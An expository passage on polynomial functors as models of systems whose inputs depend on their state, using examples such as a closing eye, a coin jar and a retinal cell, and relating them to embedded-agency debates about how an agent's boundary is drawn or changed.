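# Polynomial interfaces and agents that modify their own boundaries

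## What is an interface, and how does a polynomial describe one?

A system's interface consists of the outputs it can give and, for each output, the inputs it can then receive. A polynomial functor (a polynomial, for short) describes a system from the outside by specifying this interface. The usual mathematical models of machines fix one set of inputs, but a polynomial lets the inputs vary with the output, so a system can be open to different kinds of influence at different times.

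When a person closes their eyes, the world can no longer affect them through light, though time still passes. *Structured Active Inference* (Smithe, 2024) uses this example to explain why a model may need inputs that depend on a system's condition. Smithe's doctoral thesis, *Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Account of the Bayesian Brain* (2022), describes an eye that perceives only if its lid is open. Spivak's lecture notes, *Mode dependent dynamical systems and polynomial functors* (2020), list opening and closing eyes alongside objects that break when pulled too hard and office workers who are sometimes busy and sometimes free.

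Does a change of this kind model an agent that alters its own boundary, the division between the agent and its environment? Shutting an eye seems to alter the boundary slightly, since the act changes what can reach the person. But the polynomial's author must specify both conditions, open and shut, in advance, and the eye can never do anything else. Writers on embedded agency argue that no boundary between agent and environment is given in advance, so they have reason to doubt that choosing from such a list is enough. Judging this requires knowing what the mathematics does, and the relevant part uses only sets and functions.

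Polynomial functors seem to go back to the category theorist André Joyal, and some computer scientists study them under the name "containers". In *Poly*, Spivak (2020) proposed polynomial functors as a natural setting for systems whose interfaces change, to replace the rather ad hoc mode-dependent networks of 2015. Cambridge University Press published the standard textbook (Niu and Spivak, 2025) in October.

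### A machine with a fixed interface

The simplest model is the Moore machine. It consists of three sets and two functions. The sets are S, the internal states; A, the inputs; and B, the outputs. The functions are

- a readout, S → B, which assigns an output to each state;
- an update, A × S → S, which takes an input and the current state and gives the next state.

The arrow stands for a function from the set on its left to the set on its right, and A × S is the set of all pairs of an input and a state. Given a starting state and a stream of inputs, the machine produces a stream of outputs.

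The free draft of the textbook *Polynomial Functors* (Niu and Spivak, 2023) gives an example with three states (left, right and bottom), two inputs (red and blue) and two outputs (0 and 1). The left state shows 0 and the other two show 1. Red leads to the left state from anywhere. Blue leads from left to right and from right to bottom, and keeps bottom where it is. Starting at the bottom and feeding in red, red, blue, red yields the outputs 1, 0, 0, 1, 0. An outsider sees only these digits, not the states. No experiment could distinguish the right state from the bottom one, because both show 1 and each input sends both to the same state.

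The interface of a Moore machine is written By^A, where the coefficient B is the set of outputs and the exponent A is the set of inputs. When only the sizes of the sets matter, numbers can replace the letters. The three-state machine has two outputs, and two inputs whatever the output, so its interface is 2y^2. The interface does not include the machine's states.

### Inputs that depend on the position

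Suppose an eye can tell light from dark and nothing more. As a Moore machine it would have two outputs, open and shut, and two inputs, light and dark, which again gives 2y^2. That is wrong for the shut eye, which would go on receiving light or dark exactly as before. The repair is to write the two outputs as separate terms, y^2 + y^2, and then to lower the exponent on the term for the shut eye:

y^2 + y

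The term y^2 represents the open eye, which receives one of two signals, or one bit. The term y, or y^1, represents the shut eye, which can receive only one signal. Because that signal has no alternative, it carries no information and only marks the passing of time.

Any polynomial has this form. In general

p = Σ y^{p[i]}, with one term for each position i.

A position is one possible output, or outward configuration, of the system. An output need not be a message to anyone. Smithe describes positions as the configurations a system may adopt, and a lowered eyelid is a configuration. The symbol p[i] stands for the set of directions at position i, which are the inputs the system can receive while in that position. The sign Σ means "add up all the terms". In the special case By^A, every position has the same directions.

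An exponent of 0 describes a position with no directions. A system in such a position cannot take another step, because it must receive a direction at each step. Niu and Spivak give the example of a coin jar that accepts a penny, a nickel, a dime or a quarter when its slot is open and nothing when it is closed. Their polynomial for the jar is y^4 + 1, where the 1 is y^0 and represents the closed slot. They also use a position with no directions for an automaton that halts once it has accepted a word. A shut eye has not halted, so its term is y, which has one direction, rather than 1.

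The number of directions can also decrease gradually from one position to another. In another of their examples, a robot on a seven-by-seven grid can stay put or move to any adjacent square, including diagonally. It has nine options in the interior, six along an edge and four in a corner. Collecting equal terms gives 25y^9 + 20y^6 + 4y^4, whose 49 positions are the 49 squares.

The notation has two limits. First, a polynomial shows how many directions there are but not what they mean. Niu and Spivak point out that a wedding menu of chicken, beef or vegetarian and an editing menu of cut, copy or paste are both y^3. The modeller supplies the meaning by attaching labels. Second, the polynomial as a whole stays the same while the system runs. When the eye shuts, the system moves from the term y^2 to the term y, both of which were in the sum from the start. At this stage, saying that the interface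 changes means that a different term applies.

The word "functor" refers to another use of p, which is to replace y with any set X and get a new set, p(X). Each element of p(X) consists of a position and a choice of an element of X for every direction at that position. If X has two elements, the eye's polynomial gives 2^2 + 2 = 6 elements, because there are four ways to label "light" and "dark" when the eye is open and two ways to label the single direction when it is shut. If X has one element, the only choice is the position, which is why p(1) is the usual symbol for the set of positions.

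### Maps of polynomials, and systems on an interface

A map of polynomials from p to q connects two interfaces. It has two parts:

- a function from the positions of p to the positions of q;
- for each position i of p, a function from the directions of q, at the position that i goes to, back to the directions of p at i.

A map from one polynomial to another sends positions of the first to positions of the second, and directions of the second back to directions of the first. Category theorists define the same map more abstractly, as a natural transformation. Niu and Spivak call these maps dependent lenses and prove that the two definitions agree.

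The coin jar example shows why the second part runs backward. The jar's owner is needy, greedy or content. A needy or greedy owner keeps the jar open and a content one keeps it closed, so the owner's position determines the jar's position. When a coin arrives at the open jar, it determines what the owner does, so the second part runs from the jar back to the owner. A needy owner spends a penny and saves anything larger, while a greedy one asks for more on receiving a penny or a nickel and accepts a dime or a quarter.

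A system on the interface p is a map

Sy^S → p.

The polynomial Sy^S has one position for each state and, at every position, one direction for each state. One can read its position as the current state and its direction as the next state. The forward part of the map is a readout, which assigns a position of p to each state. The backward part is an update, which for each state s turns every direction at the position assigned to s into a next state. If p is By^A, the map is exactly a Moore machine.

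There is an equivalent way to package the same information, as a function

S → p(S).

By the rule for p(X), such a function assigns each state a position and, for every direction at that position, a next state. This kind of function is called a coalgebra, and Spivak (2026) relies on coalgebras heavily in *Interactions that reshape the interfaces of the interacting parties*. Spivak had already shown in *Poly* that the three descriptions coincide when the interface is By^A, and that the last two also apply to any polynomial.

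Suppose the owner of an eye has three states: awake, asleep and stirring. A function S → p(S) sends each state to the eye's position and the owner's state one time step later, which depends on light or darkness only when the eye is open. The awake state goes to "open; light to awake, dark to asleep", the asleep state to "shut; next stirring", and the stirring state to "shut; next awake". With three states, p(S) has 3^2 + 3 = 12 elements. The interface constrains what a system can do but leaves nearly all of its behaviour undetermined, since each state may go to any of the 12 elements, giving 12 × 12 × 12 = 1,728 different systems with these states.

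A system can close its input port in the same way while it runs a longer computation. The adding machine in Spivak's lecture notes has the interface y^{ℕ×ℕ} + y + ℕy, where ℕ is the set of natural numbers. In its ready position, it takes in a pair of numbers. It then becomes busy and moves one unit per time step from the left number to the right. Given 2 and 3, it passes through the pairs (1, 4) and (0, 5), outputs 5 and becomes ready again. It can't receive new numbers while busy, because the busy position has only one direction, which marks the passing of a time step.

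In all these cases, the available inputs depend on the public position, never directly on the hidden state. The asleep and stirring states share the position "shut", so they must have the same directions. Niu and Spivak defend this restriction by arguing that the interface should capture everything about how a system interacts with the outside world. If the ways of acting on a system changed, an outsider could detect the change, so the position must have changed too. This is plausible for an eyelid but fits less well for a person who has stopped listening with no outward sign. The model has to treat sound as still reaching them, with an update that gives the same next state whatever the sound is. Ignoring an input is therefore different from having no such input in this formalism, even when the difference doesn't affect what the person does next.

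### Several systems side by side

The parallel product, with the symbol ⊗, places two interfaces next to each other. A position of p ⊗ q is a pair of positions, one from each, and a direction there is a pair of directions:

p ⊗ q = Σ y^{p[i] × q[j]}, with one term for each pair of positions i and j.

In practice one multiplies the coefficients and multiplies the exponents. (Ordinary multiplication of polynomials adds the exponents. It describes a system that receives an input through one interface or the other at each step, where ⊗ requires an input through both.)

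Put the eye next to a lamp that is lit or unlit and that nothing outside can switch. The lamp has two positions with one direction each, so its interface is 2y. Niu and Spivak give the same interface to a "blind" paddler, who can hold the paddle left or right and perceives nothing. The product is

(y^2 + y) ⊗ 2y = 2y^{2×1} + 2y^{1×1} = 2y^2 + 2y.

The pair has four positions. It can receive a bit in the two where the eye is open, and only the passing of time in the two where the eye is shut. If the shut eye were represented by 1 instead of y, the product would be 2y^2 + 2, and the lamp would freeze along with the eye the first time the eye closed, because each direction for the pair combines one from the eye with one from the lamp.

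The product does not connect the two systems, so the lamp may be lit while the open eye receives "dark". Connecting them requires an interaction pattern, which is a map from several interfaces placed side by side to one outer interface. The pattern determines what each interface receives and from where. Maps compose, so a system on the inner interfaces and an interaction pattern together give a system on the outer interface.

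The smallest useful outer interface is y itself, with one position and one direction. A system on y is a closed system. An outsider sees the same thing whatever happens inside and has only one thing to feed in, so nothing outside can make a difference. A map from p to y has no choice to make about positions. All it does is pick one direction for each position of p, so that the inside supplies every input the inside needs. From 2y^2 + 2y to y there are 2 × 2 × 1 × 1 = 4 such maps. One of them shows the eye the lamp as it is, one shows it the reverse, and the remaining two show it constant light or constant darkness. The faithful one looks like this:

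| Eye | Lamp | Directions available to the pair | Direction the pattern supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | lit | light, dark | light |
| open | unlit | light, dark | dark |
| shut | lit | time passes | time passes |
| shut | unlit | time passes | time passes |

Suppose the lamp alternates between lit and unlit at every step, and the eye's owner is the three-state sleeper. The combined system has 3 × 2 = 6 states, and because it is closed, its whole behaviour is a single function from those six states to themselves. Suppose the owner starts awake with the lamp lit. The owner sees light and stays awake while the lamp goes out, then sees darkness and falls asleep as the lamp comes on. Next the owner stirs as the lamp goes out, then wakes as it comes on, completing a four-step cycle. The other two states, asleep with the lamp unlit and stirring with it lit, lead into the cycle within two steps.

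## Why do embedded agents raise a problem about boundaries?

If we renamed the six states of the closed eye-and-lamp system 1 to 6, the function on them would still predict everything that happens, but we could no longer tell from it where the eye ends and the lamp begins. That division came from the author, who built the system out of two interfaces. A real agent has no author outside its world to supply the division. It is embedded, which means that it is made of the same stuff as its environment, and that both the environment and the agent can change the agent's parts.

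### Alexei and Emmy

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), an informal survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains the difficulty through two characters. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. He observes it only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so the game amounts to a function from sequences of button presses to sequences of pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game and nothing in it can alter him.

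Emmy lives in the world she acts on and is smaller than it, so she can't store a complete model of it. Her brain is part of that world, so she can work on it to improve herself, but she can also spoil her own goals by mistake. Her choice of action is also an event in her environment.

Most theories of rational action describe agents like Alexei. Demski and Garrabrant's main example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner. AIXI considers every computable environment, favours those with short programs that fit its observations so far, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. At each step it sends one action and receives one observation and one reward, and nothing else passes between it and the environment.

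Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic". AIXI considers only computable environments, but AIXI itself is not computable, so none of those environments could contain it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if AIXI's environment includes another agent running AIXI, the true environment lies outside the class that AIXI considers, so AIXI has no correct hypothesis to find.

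Demski and Garrabrant's central complaint is that an embedded agent does not face an environment of type "function". To pick the best action, one normally needs a function that gives an outcome for every available action, including the ones the agent will not take. Alexei has such a function. Emmy will in fact take only one action, and since she is part of the environment, a complete description of the environment already includes which one. It is then unclear what "the outcome of the other action" refers to. (The update of a Moore machine has the type that Emmy lacks, since it covers even inputs that never arrive.)

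The five-and-ten problem shows how an agent that reasons about its own program can make a bad choice. The agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, wants only money, and knows its own program. The program searches for a proof of some statement of the form "if I take the 5 I get x, and if I take the 10 I get y". If it finds one with x greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. Now consider the statement "if I take the 5 I get 5, and if I take the 10 I get 0". If the agent found a proof of this statement, it would take the 5 and get $5, so the first half would be true. The second half would also be true, because "I take the 10" would be false, and in logic a conditional with a false first part is true. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true, and the agent can prove this too. By Löb's theorem, if the agent can prove that a proof of P would imply P, it can also prove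 P. So an agent that searches long enough finds the proof and takes the $5.

Using probabilities doesn't solve the agent's problem. If the agent is certain it will take the $10, it can't calculate the expected payoff of taking the $5, because that requires dividing by a probability of zero. Demski and Garrabrant attribute the problem to the agent not knowing how to separate itself from its environment.

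Emmy's input and output channels can't be taken for granted either. The world is much larger than Emmy and may contain copies of her. Suppose two robots run the same program and have had the same experiences. Demski and Garrabrant say that whether one robot's decision to raise an arm controls one arm or two depends on how one draws the boundary around "yourself". If the boundary includes both robots, the movement of the second robot's arm is both something the first robot sees and something it does, so inputs and outputs can't be cleanly separated.

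Finally, Emmy's parts can change. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) makes this the basic condition of having a body, in that the agent's sensors, its policy (its rule for choosing actions) and its actuators (the parts that carry them out) all belong to the environment's state. Simulated agents usually don't meet this condition, because their senses and available actions sit outside the simulated world, so nothing in that world can change them. An intermediate case would be a simulated agent that must gather some resource to keep its eyesight sharp. An agent might also grow or lose limbs, which would change what it can sense and how it can move.

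### Three claims about the boundary

The remark that an embedded agent has no clean boundary can mean at least three things:

- Nothing fixes the boundary beforehand.
- An observer can draw the boundary in several ways.
- The agent can alter the boundary from inside.

An agent's boundary may not be fixed in advance, it may depend on who describes the agent, and the agent may be able to change it. Each of these claims can hold without the others, though people often confuse them. A living cell builds its own membrane, so no one fixed its boundary beforehand, yet almost everyone draws that boundary in the same place. One person may count only a thermostat's dial and sensor as the agent while another includes the furnace, but neither choice alters the apparatus. A robot may alter itself by swapping one gripper for another, even though its designers listed every permissible gripper and stated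 exactly which parts belong to the robot.

*Embedded Agency* contains material relevant to all three claims. The missing channels bear on whether anything fixes the boundary, the two robots on whether an observer can choose where to draw it, and the modifiable parts on whether an agent can alter it from inside. But the essay surveys obstacles and does not offer a theory of boundaries, so it leaves open how the claims depend on one another. The distinction between the claims matters for polynomials because the eye's polynomial helps only with the third.

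### Several boundaries for one agent

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) make the fullest recent case that a system's boundary is a matter of choice. They take agency to be a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. They adopt an account on which a system has agency if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a commitment the observer has to make, and they call the four commitments together a reference frame.

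Abel and colleagues illustrate the boundary with the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. Depending on the activity, the stick may count as part of what the person acts and observes with. A person feeling for the kerb uses the stick much like a finger, but it becomes an object they observe when they inspect it for cracks. Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal definition of a frame to later work.

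*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) gives a mathematical treatment of the boundary in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. A program that learns to play a video game usually shrinks the image of the screen before analysing it. One can treat the shrinking as part of the environment, so that the agent receives a small image, or as part of the agent, which then receives the full screen. The same code runs either way, but the best achievable score may differ, because an agent that receives the full screen could in principle use details that the shrinking destroys.

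Jiang's worked example shows that the best policy can differ as well. It starts with a game that ends in a random win or loss, where earlier moves can raise the chance of winning. Jiang then replaces the final lottery with a random move to one of two rooms. The left button wins in room A and the right button wins in room B, but the player's input looks the same in both. If the boundary is drawn so that the agent receives the identity of the room, its best policy is to press the matching button, which always wins, so its earlier moves make no difference. If the boundary hides the room, the best policy is to use the earlier moves to make room A as likely as possible and then press left. A learner that could not see the rooms would therefore gain nothing from studying an expert who could.

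Abel and colleagues cite a numbered proposition of Jiang's for the claim that optimal policies depend on the boundary. That proposition concerns whether data can verify a certain assumption of learning theory, and the support for the claim about policies comes from this worked example. One example is enough to show that the dependence can occur, but not how often it matters.

Some of Jiang's findings support the objection that the choice of boundary is only bookkeeping. A fixed policy has the same expected reward wherever the boundary lies, since one can estimate that reward by running the policy and averaging the results. Many learning algorithms also behave identically under every choice. But the choice can change what one can prove about the agent's reward. Jiang's smallest example has a single action, which earns 1 in one situation and 0 in another, equally likely one. The program predicts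 0.5 for both, and the agent earns 0.5 on average wherever the boundary lies. If the boundary lets the agent tell the situations apart, the prediction has a mean squared error of 0.25, and a standard theorem guarantees an average reward of only 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5. If the boundary merges the situations, the prediction is exactly right and the guarantee is 0.5.

The choice of boundary affects what an analyst can say about events, including what would be best and what a theorem guarantees, but not the events themselves. It also affects whether the analyst can say that an agent changed itself. *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (2026) compares a neural network alone, the network together with the optimiser that adjusts it, and a whole automated pipeline that designs networks. The optimiser's adjustments come from outside the network but from inside the system that includes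 both. The paper concludes that every claim of self-modification must state its unit of analysis, and that widening the boundary changes which system the claim is about without making the original system more able to modify itself.

*Dalek* (2026) reaches a similar view about software agents built from a language model and surrounding tools. If the model writes a new component while running, whether that component becomes part of the agent depends on the file system, the loader and the operator. One cannot decide whether "the agent modifies itself" is true until someone draws the agent's boundary.

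Abel and colleagues come close to a deeper difficulty when they grant that choosing a boundary may amount to choosing which system to discuss. If every new boundary picks out a new system, an agent never changes its boundary but is replaced by another agent. To say that an agent changes its own boundary, we need an account of what stays the same across the change. A polynomial easily provides one, since the eye's owner has a single set of states whether the eye is open or shut. It's less obvious what would stay the same if the agent absorbed something new.

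### Cartesian frames

Garrabrant went on to develop a formalism in which the boundary is explicitly a matter of choice. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, present it to philosophers. A Cartesian frame over a set W of possible worlds consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a function

A × E → W,

which assigns a world to each pair of options. Mathematicians know these objects as Chu spaces. When the sets are finite, a frame is a matrix with the agent's options as rows, the environment's as columns and worlds as entries. The eye and the lamp give a 2 × 2 example, with three possible worlds:

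| | Lamp lit | Lamp unlit |
|---|---|---|
| **Eye open** | light seen | darkness seen |
| **Eye shut** | nothing seen | nothing seen |

Swapping rows and columns gives a frame in which the lamp is the agent and the eye is its environment. If the eye and lamp together count as one agent, that agent has four options and its environment has only one, so the matrix is a single column: light, darkness, nothing, nothing. Garrabrant and colleagues treat rows with identical entries as the same act, which leaves three options. If the worlds also specified whether the lamp was on while the lid was closed, all four would remain distinct. All these frames describe the same set of worlds, and the formalism gives none of them priority.

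Cartesian frames thus give a clear meaning to the claim that an observer can draw the boundary in several ways. They help less with Emmy's difficulty in choosing. Garrabrant and colleagues start from the assumption that the agent can freely choose among its options, and the matrix lists a world for every option, chosen or not. Within each frame, the environment is still of type "function".

How do frames handle change? One device is a map between frames. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a driver who can take a seaside road or a highway, in rain, cloud or sun, and who then discovers a third road through the countryside. The matrix before the discovery has two rows and the one after has three. A map from one frame to another sends the agent's options forward and the environment's options backward. It must satisfy

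a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f

for every option a of the first agent and every option f of the second environment, where g is the forward function, h the backward one, and the symbols · and ⋆ stand for the two frames' ways of producing a world. In words, both routes must lead to the same world. The pattern resembles a map of polynomials, except that here the backward part cannot depend on the agent's option. For the driver, the map matches each old road and each kind of weather with its counterpart. It records that the later driver can do whatever the earlier one could, but the discovery itself appears in neither matrix.

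Frames can also treat one agent at different times. Garrabrant and colleagues model a commitment by treating the agent after committing, when it has fewer options, as a subagent of the agent before committing. *Time in Cartesian Frames*, the last post in Garrabrant's original 2020 series, extends this idea with a game in which two players, Yosef and Zoe, build a three-digit binary number. Yosef picks the first digit, Zoe the second and Yosef the third. At the start Yosef has eight options, because he can combine either first digit with any of four ways to answer Zoe's digit. He cannot yet observe Zoe's digit in the theory's sense, since his first move can't depend on it.

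Garrabrant then moves the choice of the first digit from Yosef to the environment. Yosef now has sixteen options, one for each way the last digit can depend on the first two, and can observe Zoe's digit. Garrabrant proves that, in general, an agent passing through time in this way never gains control over facts and never loses the ability to condition on them.

The boundary really does move here, since a choice that belonged to the agent comes to belong to its environment. But the modeller moves it, by fixing the set of complete histories at the start and choosing which divisions of that set count as moments. No row of the matrix is an act by which Yosef changes his own frame. Garrabrant writes of having only touched the surface of time, and the theory has no law that determines the next frame from the current frame and an act. Polynomials have something like this in a system's update, which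 determines the next position along with the next state.

### Six tests

The six tests below can be used to assess a claim that a model shows an agent changing its own boundary. The set is original to this reference, and a model may fail most of the tests and still be useful.

Alteration from inside requires a change (test 1) and an inside cause (test 2). Test 3 requires more than new signals, because the signals that cross a boundary can change while every object stays on its own side. Tests 4 and 5 come from the claim that nothing fixes the boundary beforehand, since an author can fix it either by listing the alternatives or by assuming that there is a boundary at all. Test 6 comes from Emmy, who reasons about herself and tries to improve. Because an observer can draw the boundary in several ways, applying any of these tests requires stating where the boundary lies before deciding who caused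 a change or what crossed over.

1. The available inputs and outputs change.
2. The agent's own activity causes the change.
3. Something passes from the environment to the agent, or from the agent to the environment.
4. The new boundary was not among the options that the author wrote into the model.
5. The boundary results from the dynamics, and the author does not assume it.
6. The agent can represent the change and choose it.

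These are tests for models, so applying them to an everyday case means asking what a model would have to contain to represent that case adequately.

| Test | Closing one's eyes | Gaining a prosthetic limb | A program that rewrites its input handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Inputs and outputs change | Yes | Yes | Yes at the input routine, no at the network card |
| 2. Own activity is the cause | Yes | In part | Depends on what counts as the program |
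| 3. Something crosses over | No | Yes, if the limb becomes part of the person | Only if code or equipment comes in from outside |
| 4. New boundary not listed | No | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |
| 5. Boundary results from the dynamics | No | Only if use settles what belongs to the person | No, if the operating system draws it |
| 6. Agent represents and chooses it | Usually | Usually | Only if it models its own code |

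Closing one's eyes clearly passes test 1, and small variations separate test 2 from test 6. If someone else covers the person's eyes, the person's activity did not cause the change. If a puff of air makes the person blink, the body caused the change but the person didn't choose it. Nothing crosses the boundary between the person and the environment in any of these cases, because the eyelid is always part of the person. This is why y^2 + y can describe the event well but show little about boundaries. The three-state sleeper in the earlier example does worse than a person would, because none of its states represents the option of shutting the eye.

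A prosthetic limb is the clearest everyday case of a transfer. An object that lay on a workbench becomes something the wearer reaches with. But an observer who draws the boundary at the skin will say that the wearer has acquired a tool, like Bohr's stick but more firmly attached. Test 2 gets a mixed answer because a prosthetist makes and fits the limb, but the wearer's practice makes it a usable hand. Gupta suggests in *The Agent-Environment Boundary* that the line between actions and observations can shift as an agent's control and understanding grow. For example, a wearer might at first watch the hand close and later simply close it. A model with two body plans, "with limb" and "without limb", fails test 4. A model in which bodies form from parts under general rules of attachment might do better.

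The program is the hardest of the three to judge. Suppose it accepts only numbers and then rewrites its input routine to accept sentences. Its inputs have changed if the boundary lies at the routine, but not if it lies at the network card, which receives the same electrical signals as before; the program has just stopped ignoring some of them. The new routine may also do nothing until an operator loads it, which raises the problem of authorship described in *Dalek*. Finally, the program might alter itself by random trial, with no representation of its own code, and it would then fail test 6 however inventive the result.

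Tests 4 and 5 may be too strict for any mathematical model to pass. A model has to begin with a set of states and some rules, and these arguably fix every boundary that could ever appear in it. For example, any routine the rewriting program could write is a string of symbols that its computer could hold from the beginning. Test 5 is difficult for a similar reason, because choosing a model's variables already divides up the world. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) goes a long way toward putting the agent inside the environment. It defines the agent as an automaton within the environment's state space, run by the environment's dynamics, with a capacity limited by its finite number of internal states. But someone still has to specify which parts of the state space are the agent.

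If the reply is right, the strict versions of both tests rule out everything, so they can't distinguish one model from another. Weaker versions remain useful. A weaker test 4 could allow the author to write down rules that generate boundaries, but not the boundaries themselves, much as the rules of chess permit positions that no one has listed. A weaker test 5 could allow the author to define what counts as a boundary, as long as the dynamics determine whether and where anything in the model meets that definition. The eye's polynomial fails both weaker tests because its author wrote down both of its positions and decided at the outset that the lid belonged to the eye.

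## How can a system's inputs and outputs depend on its state?

The 2015 theory of mode-dependent networks, the first version of what became polynomial interfaces, describes how a system's state can determine what it is able to receive. It starts from cases like a phone that cannot connect to any cell tower in airplane mode but can connect again after leaving that mode. The theory is therefore relevant to tests 1 and 2, which concern whether an agent's available inputs and outputs change and whether the agent's own activity causes the change.

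### Boxes whose ports come and go

The 2015 theory represents a system from the outside as a box with input ports and output ports. Each port carries values from some set, such as a brightness between 0 and 1, and an input to the box consists of one value for each input port. A box with no input ports has exactly one input, because there is only one way to assign values to no ports, so it behaves like the shut eye's term y.

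A modal box is a pair (M, X), where M is a set of modes and X is a function that assigns a box to each mode. For the phone, M might contain "normal" and "airplane", with a port for tower signals in the first box and no such port in the second. A modal dynamical system on (M, X) consists of

- a set S of states;
- a function q: S → M, which assigns a mode to each state;
- for each state s, a value for every output port of the box X(q(s));
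- for each state s, a function from the inputs of X(q(s)) to S, which gives the next state.

An input changes the state, the new state may belong to another mode, and the next input may then have to arrive through different ports. A phone has an enormous number of states, since every stored message makes a difference, but q sorts them all into two modes. The author of the model chooses M at the start, so no state can ever lead to a mode outside it. (The theory also lets the modes determine which boxes connect to which, a separate matter from what a single box can receive.)

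The theory's running example begins with a crude model of a nerve cell in the retina. The cell has three modes:

| Mode | Input port for light | Output | Next mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| polarized (at rest) | present, any brightness from 0 to 1 | 1 | depolarized if the light is strong enough, otherwise polarized |
| depolarized (firing) | missing | 0 | hyperpolarized |
| hyperpolarized (just after firing) | missing | 0 | polarized |

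The cell's state consists of a mode and a positive number a, which measures how far the cell has adapted to light. A resting cell fires if the brightness x of the light exceeds a by at least a fixed threshold α. Firing raises a by x/β, where β is a constant greater than 1, and each step in which the cell doesn't fire divides a by β.

Take α = 0.5 and β = 2, and let light of brightness 0.8 reach a resting cell with a = 0.2. The difference is 0.6, so the cell fires and a rises to 0.6. Over the next two steps the cell becomes hyperpolarized and then polarized again, while a falls to 0.3 and then to 0.15. The cell has no input port for light during those two steps. If light of brightness 0.6 arrives next, the difference is 0.45 and the cell stays at rest, but a falls to 0.075, so light of the same brightness makes it fire at the next step. The adaptation a therefore affects how the cell responds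 to light but not whether it can receive light, which depends only on the mode.

### From modes to positions

Modal boxes need a set of modes and then a separate box for each mode. In *Poly*, Spivak put both into a single polynomial. Each mode m contributes one term, whose coefficient is the set of outputs available in m and whose exponent is the set of inputs:

p = Σ Out(m) y^{In(m)}, with one term for each mode m.

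Spivak's example is a robot with the interface

y^{A₁A₂} + y + By.

In the first mode the robot receives a pair of inputs, one from the set A₁ and one from A₂. In the second and third modes it receives only the passing of time, but in the third it gives an output from the set B.

A position is more specific than a mode because it also fixes the output. If A₁, A₂ and B have three, four and five elements, the robot has three modes but seven positions, and its polynomial is y^12 + y + 5y. Collecting terms gives y^12 + 6y, which no longer shows that one of the six positions is the silent mode and the other five are outputs. Keeping track of the modes therefore requires recording them as labels.

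The nerve cell's interface can be simplified even more. Its three modes and two outputs give 2y^{[0,1]} + 4y, where [0,1] is the set of brightnesses, but the cell only occupies three of the six positions. Because it outputs 1 exactly when it can receive light, the interface y^{[0,1]} + y describes it just as well. This is the eye's y^2 + y with a continuous range of brightness in place of two levels.

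When the output does not reveal the mode, the modeller has to add the mode to the position. Niu and Spivak do this for a machine that reads characters from a file. Its state is a pair (s, t), where s is the current place in the file and t is the place to stop. The machine is ready if s = t and busy otherwise, and its position is "ready" or "busy" together with the current character. A four-letter file has ten pairs with s no greater than t, so with 256 possible characters the interface is 256y^10 + 256y.

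Suppose the file contains "word" and the machine is ready at the letter w. When it receives the pair (2, 4), it shows o and becomes busy. Two ticks later it has passed r and reached d, where it is ready for a new pair. An earlier version with a fixed interface had to accept new pairs even while it was reading, which Niu and Spivak call awkward.

A system's position can also be any real number, instead of one of a few modes. Spivak's research proposal *Functorial Dynamics and Interaction* gives the example of Lineland, whose inhabitants live on a number line. An inhabitant to the left of zero can only hear, and so receives one number at a time. From zero onward it can also see, and receives two, so it can gain or lose sight by moving along the line.

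*Poly* also generalises the states. Spivak defines a mode-dependent dynamical system as an interface p, a polynomial of states that carries a structure called a comonoid, and a map from the polynomial of states to p. The positions of the polynomial of states are the states themselves, and the directions at a state are the moves that lead out of it. The comonoid structure specifies

- for each state, a move that stays there;
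- for each move, the state where it ends;
- for each move followed by a second move, a single move that combines them.

Staying put before or after a move must not change the move, and the result of three moves in a row must not depend on how they are grouped. Mathematicians call such a structure a category. The map to p assigns a position to each state and turns every direction received at that position into a move.

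The extra structure records the system's history. In the simplest case, the polynomial Sy^S from the first section, there is exactly one move from any state to any other, so a move records only where the system ended up. A richer structure can have several moves between the same two states, so a move can also record how the system got there. Spivak describes the coalgebras S → p(S), which correspond to the simplest case, as systems that do not record their history.

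### An eye that shuts in bright light

For example, an eye could have two states, open and closed, and close after receiving bright light, then reopen one tick later. Its interface is y^2 + y, where the open position has two directions, "dim" and "bright", and the closed position has one, "tick".

| State | Position | Accepted input | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | open | dim | open |
| open | open | bright | closed |
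| closed | shut | tick | open |

The table has no rows for a closed eye that receives dim or bright light, because the update function doesn't cover those cases. Suppose the eye starts open and the light outside is dim for one step, bright for three and then dim again:

| Step | State | Light outside | Input received | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | open | dim | dim | open |
| 2 | open | bright | bright | closed |
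| 3 | closed | bright | tick | open |
| 4 | open | bright | bright | closed |
| 5 | closed | dim | tick | open |

In steady bright light, the eye alternates between open and closed, so it receives light only at every other step. Changing the light at steps 3 and 5, when the eye is closed, would not change the run.

The effect on what can reach the eye shows up in the algebra as well. Substituting the polynomial into itself gives an interface for two ticks at a time:

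(y^2 + y)^2 + (y^2 + y) = y^4 + 2y^3 + 2y^2 + y.

Each position of this new polynomial specifies where the eye is now and where it will be next for every input it might receive. Spivak reads such positions as strategies. The exponent is the number of two-input sequences that can arrive. An eye that starts open and never shuts corresponds to the term y^4, since either kind of light can arrive at both steps. The blinking eye, when it starts open, corresponds to one of the y^3 terms, because it can receive only dim then dim, dim then bright, or bright then tick. The other y^3 term corresponds to an eye that shuts after dim light.

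Two of the blinking eye's three input sequences, dim then dim and bright then tick, end with the eye open. With Sy^S as the polynomial of states, both count as the same move from open to open. If the moves are the input sequences themselves, the two remain distinct, and the second shows that the lid closed along the way.

### What shuts the eye?

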